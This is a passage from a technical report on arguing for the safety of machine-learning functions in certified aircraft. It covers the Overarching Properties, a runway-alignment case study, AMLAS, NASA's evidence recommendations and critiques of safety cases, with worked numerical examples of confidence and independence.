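With a new technology, the applicant also has to propose the objectives and justify them. Developers might satisfy a checklist by showing that they tested the network on a separate set of images, but in an argument they also have to explain why those images, in that number, support the claim. This gives regulators more to do, because they have to judge the reasoning as well as confirm that the developers did the work. Daw and Holloway accept that regulators will need new processes for this.

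### Three properties for any product

The FAA sponsored workshops to reduce the objectives of existing standards to a few general ones. The result was the Overarching Properties, which a working group presented to the public in September 2016. The group spent most of the next two years developing criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies exposed weaknesses in that approach. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) therefore describes the properties without any criteria. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build and evaluate arguments related to the properties.

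The last column of the table gives mistakes that could occur in the ordinary code of the braking system.

| Property | What must be true | A mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely records what the stakeholders need | The requirements leave out temporary signs |
| Correctness | The product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions | A programmer writes "more than 6" detections instead of "at least 6" |
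| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact | A leftover line silences the alert when the parking-brake sensor fails |

The properties depend heavily on the safety assessment. The stakeholders' needs include those that the assessment identifies, and an impact is unacceptable if it compromises the assessment. But the properties do not cover how engineers carry out the assessment. The framework also assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. An applicant must state both assumptions but does not have to justify them.

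The properties differ from familiar qualities of a network, such as robustness. Daw and Holloway explain that a required degree of robustness belongs to Intent, and the tests that check it belong to Correctness. The applicant must also argue under Innocuity that the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range.

Holloway's document is not official guidance, although the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract for an applicant to know what to do. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, and list 14 case studies, five of which involve machine learning. The list shows that engineers can write such arguments for many kinds of product, but it includes no case in which a regulator approved a learned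 function because of such an argument.

Three of the five come from *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025), which presents arguments for a landing-guidance camera system, collision-avoidance networks and an engine monitor. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology and its use. The landing argument concentrated on training data, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar images, while the collision-avoidance argument combined formal verification with run-time protection. A regulator could compare such arguments across applicants to identify good practice, but a common method may take many cases to emerge.

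### The arguments for the runway system

Paul and colleagues apply the properties to the learned part of their hypothetical runway alignment system, which consists of the neural network and the input filter that should block unfamiliar images. They write one argument for each property, based on *premises*, statements that need evidence of their own. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe this evidence, so the last column lists suitable kinds.

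| Property | Main premises | Evidence that could support them |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples. The network works only within its intended scope. | Reviews by stakeholders and engineers, checks of images and labels, tests of the filter |
| Correctness | The developers trained the network properly. Separate test data represent the operating conditions. The network meets its requirements on those data, before and after installation. | Training records, analysis of the data, test results on both versions |
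| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the learned part. A requirement on this part or on the system that receives its output mitigates each one. | The safety assessment, with links from each failure condition to a requirement |

Training data appear under Intent because they partly serve as a specification. Programmers write ordinary software from detailed requirements, but training data largely determine what a network learns, so a wrong label is comparable to a wrong requirement.

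For Correctness, Paul and colleagues want development to be logically independent of qualification, the final check of the network, with separate data for each. Developers who know the qualification images may produce a network that does well only on those images. Knowledge of the training data may bias the qualification towards passing or failing the network. The public dataset used for the runway system would only poorly satisfy this premise. Its training and test images come from one collection, so if the simulator left out rubber marks, they are missing from both.

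Qualification covers the network at two stages, first after all training and optimisation, and then on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Paul and colleagues believe that their other premises make further checks during development unnecessary. Agogino and colleagues are more cautious and also ask for evidence of the model's performance during development.

### Proving that nothing harmful is left over

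Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can identify the unnecessary part of a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. If some part of the network could have an unacceptable impact, it would do so through a failure condition, but the requirements already mitigate every failure condition.

The logic is easy to check with sets. Let *F* be all the failure conditions of the learned part, *L* the ones on the engineers' list, and *M* the ones that a requirement mitigates. The premises are

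*F* ⊆ *L* and *L* ⊆ *M*, so *F* ⊆ *M*

Engineers can confirm the second premise by checking each item on the list. The first is much harder to confirm because there is no natural limit to the specific circumstances in which a network may fail.

A general entry for "any wrong output" would complete the list, but the second premise would then be the difficult one, because someone would have to show that the rest of the aircraft can handle any wrong output. This is close to the black-box assumption the XQ-58A team made for its learned pilot.

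The conclusion also depends on the product meeting the requirements meant to mitigate the failures. This affects an earlier case by the same group, for a level D network that estimates the health of a backup battery. Paul and colleagues say that their arguments for it sufficiently considered all safety risks. Daw and Holloway report that the group established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data did not fully represent real use. If the Innocuity argument relies on the network meeting its requirements, and nobody has fully shown that it does, then Innocuity is also in doubt.

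Daw and Holloway count this as a success for the method because the argument exposed a gap in the evidence, but EASA's objectives for data would probably have exposed the same gap.

### Joining the argument to the rest of the aircraft

Paul and colleagues use the properties in what they call a *hybrid* approach, in which the arguments cover only the learned part. Engineers can approve the cameras, the flight management system and the autopilot under existing standards, such as DO-178C for software, so they don't have to rewrite the approval of the whole aircraft. However, the argument then depends on assumptions about the equipment that supplies the network's inputs and uses its outputs.

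One assumption is that images are prepared the same way in training, testing and flight. In the runway system, this preparation reduces each square of 256 pixels to the average of its 16 brightest. Suppose the runway has a brightness of 0.3, and a painted line with a brightness of 1 crosses the square in a strip one pixel wide. The line covers 16 pixels, so the result is 1. If the flight software instead averages all 256 pixels, the result is about 0.34, and the line almost disappears. The network has not changed, but its test results no longer apply. The arguments for the network would not reveal this mistake, because image preparation is covered by the conventional process.

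Another assumption concerns the flight management system, which must announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. The Innocuity argument needs only that this requirement exists and that meeting it would sufficiently mitigate the failure. Other engineers verify separately that the system meets it. Whether the announcement would come soon enough depends on the length of a cycle, which the requirement does not give. At one image per second, the rate in the dataset, ten cycles take 10 seconds, but the aircraft could leave the runway in about 4. At ten images per second, they take 1 second. Paul and colleagues offer the requirement only as a simple illustration.

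All three properties must also refer to the same context. If the Intent argument covers night landings but the Correctness argument uses only daylight images, the two together do not support a claim about the system, even if each is sound.

### Where the runway argument still lacks evidence

The four premises below matter most, because a failure of any one could invalidate the safety claim even if the others held.

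| Premise | Why it matters | What Paul and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment finds every failure condition | Nobody will have planned for a missing one | A sample list with six entries |
| The test data represent real operation | Measured errors would otherwise not apply in service | Simulated images of one runway, with no case that they represent others |
| The filter blocks unfamiliar images | The network could otherwise give wrong values with no warning | A place for the filter in the design |
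| The rest of the system handles wrong outputs | A network cannot recognise its own mistake on an ordinary image | One sample requirement, with no test of it |

The project therefore describes most of the important evidence without producing it, partly by choice. When Paul and colleagues scored possible systems to study, they gave a weight of zero to the amount of existing verification evidence and their highest weight, nine, to factors such as the complexity of the AI and FAA interest. They did carry out the sample hazard assessment, write the requirements and encode them in a formal language, so that a tool could assemble an assurance case once evidence became available.

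Their open questions confirm where the gaps are. Three correspond to the last three rows of the table: how to define an unfamiliar image, how to test efficiently whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. They also ask how to estimate a network's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, and whether the arguments could include some explanation of how a network works. They say several of these questions need answers before anyone can rigorously validate the approach, which for now is a plan for an argument at level A.

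### A process from York and a catalogue from NASA

The University of York offers developers more direction. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with templates for the argument. The process has six stages:

1. Define the learned component's role and the safety requirements it must help to meet.
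2. Turn these into requirements that developers can check on a model.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the way the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model on new inputs.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements in the finished system.

Each stage has a template with blanks for the details of the system. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, the process yields 34 documents or other pieces of evidence. Developers often have to return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that a detector fails in fog, for example, they may need to tighten a requirement and collect more images.

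Agogino and colleagues took a third approach, compiling for NASA the kinds of evidence that a regulator might need. By their definition, evidence must include a checkable statement, such as "the network missed 2,400 of 26,393 signs", and the test records behind it.

| | Overarching Properties | AMLAS | NASA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Three properties of the finished product | Safety requirements for the whole system | The life cycle of a learned component |
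| What developers get | Claims to argue for, with a free choice of methods | Six stages with argument templates | Kinds of evidence and possible activities |
| What they must still settle | Which evidence would be convincing | How to set precise safety measures and justify the data | How much evidence each level of criticality needs |

Developers could combine the three by following the stages of AMLAS, collecting evidence from NASA's catalogue, and using it to argue for the three properties. They would still not know when they had enough evidence. Agogino and colleagues call their evidence relevant and necessary, but leave what is sufficient for a later revision. Paterson and colleagues likewise describe choosing precise measures for safety requirements as an open problem.

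AMLAS has had little use in aviation. The University of York lists three examples of its use: a satellite system that detects wildfires, the pedestrian braking system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The wildfire system is the closest to aerospace, and its developers completed a full argument about two hazards, missed fires and false alarms. But the system does not control a vehicle, so it provides little evidence of how well AMLAS would work for a level A function on an aircraft.

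Air traffic control has a more relevant example, built with a different framework. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulation of UK airspace is accurate enough for training and testing AI controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) supplies measurements for two of the main claims, which concern how well the simulation matches real airspace and how faithfully it reproduces exercises from a course for human controllers. This work provides evidence as well as an argument, but the argument covers only the simulator. Keane and colleagues assume that they can assess the simulator separately from the AI controllers, and acknowledge that the two together may need their own assurance case.

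### The risk of arguing for what one already believes

In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also said there was little evidence that safety cases are effective. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

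The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of service. They missed the chance to find the design flaws that led to the fire. This shows that a safety case can be completed and still miss a hazard that an open-minded search might have found, though one bad case does not discredit the method.

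The lack of evidence is a problem for checklists too. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has a good safety record, but point out that little is known about whether the standards are the reason. Skilled engineers, cautious designs and pilots who catch mistakes might explain much of that record. The case for DO-178C therefore rests on decades of experience without a clear account of what worked, and assurance arguments for learned functions lack even that experience.

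### Independent review and explicit doubts

One reply is that a written argument lets outsiders find its weaknesses. Paul and colleagues expect each system's plan to suit the system's assurance level, and note that plans under DO-178C specify how independent the checkers of certain objectives must be. But reviewers with the same training may miss the same flaw. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is 9% if their mistakes are independent, but about 20% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

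Planting known flaws in an argument and counting how many the reviewers find would help to measure how well they detect flaws. The test would need many planted flaws, because if reviewers found 17 of 20, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, at 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to the kinds of flaw the organisers thought to plant, which are probably easier to find than the ones nobody expects.

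Another reply is to make doubts part of the argument by requiring its writers to look for defeaters and answer them. According to Paul and colleagues, Varchev and colleagues did this in their three aviation cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes using large language models to generate defeaters. Some of these suggestions may expose gaps that the developers are too familiar with the system to notice, and a reviewer can reject a bad one in a few minutes. However, developers may stop looking for defeaters once they have answered the model's list.

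Daw and Holloway oppose using automation to construct these arguments while the technology is new, because applicants and regulators first need to work out for themselves what would be convincing. This caution seems right for the tool that Paul and colleagues want to use to assemble assurance cases. It applies less to a program that only raises objections and leaves people to judge them.

### Putting a number on confidence

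Some researchers try to calculate how confident a reader should be in the final claim. Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs ten premises, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 50%, if no two premises can be false together, to 95%, if all ten would be false in the same circumstances.

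Even high confidence in a safety argument may not be enough for a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, but thinks it would be 10⁻⁵ if the argument were wrong. The doubt alone adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, to the expected rate, which is a hundred times the limit. Reducing this contribution to 10⁻⁹ would require 99.99% confidence in the argument. That figure seems hard to justify for premises such as "the safety assessment found every failure condition".

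*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) calculates, while an aviation system is operating, how confident one can be that particular properties hold. The results supplement the evidence from development and form part of a *dynamic* assurance case, which can change as conditions do. If confidence drops, the aircraft could slow down or switch to a backup. However, the calculation relies on its own model of the uncertainty, and the paper leaves validation of that model to future work.
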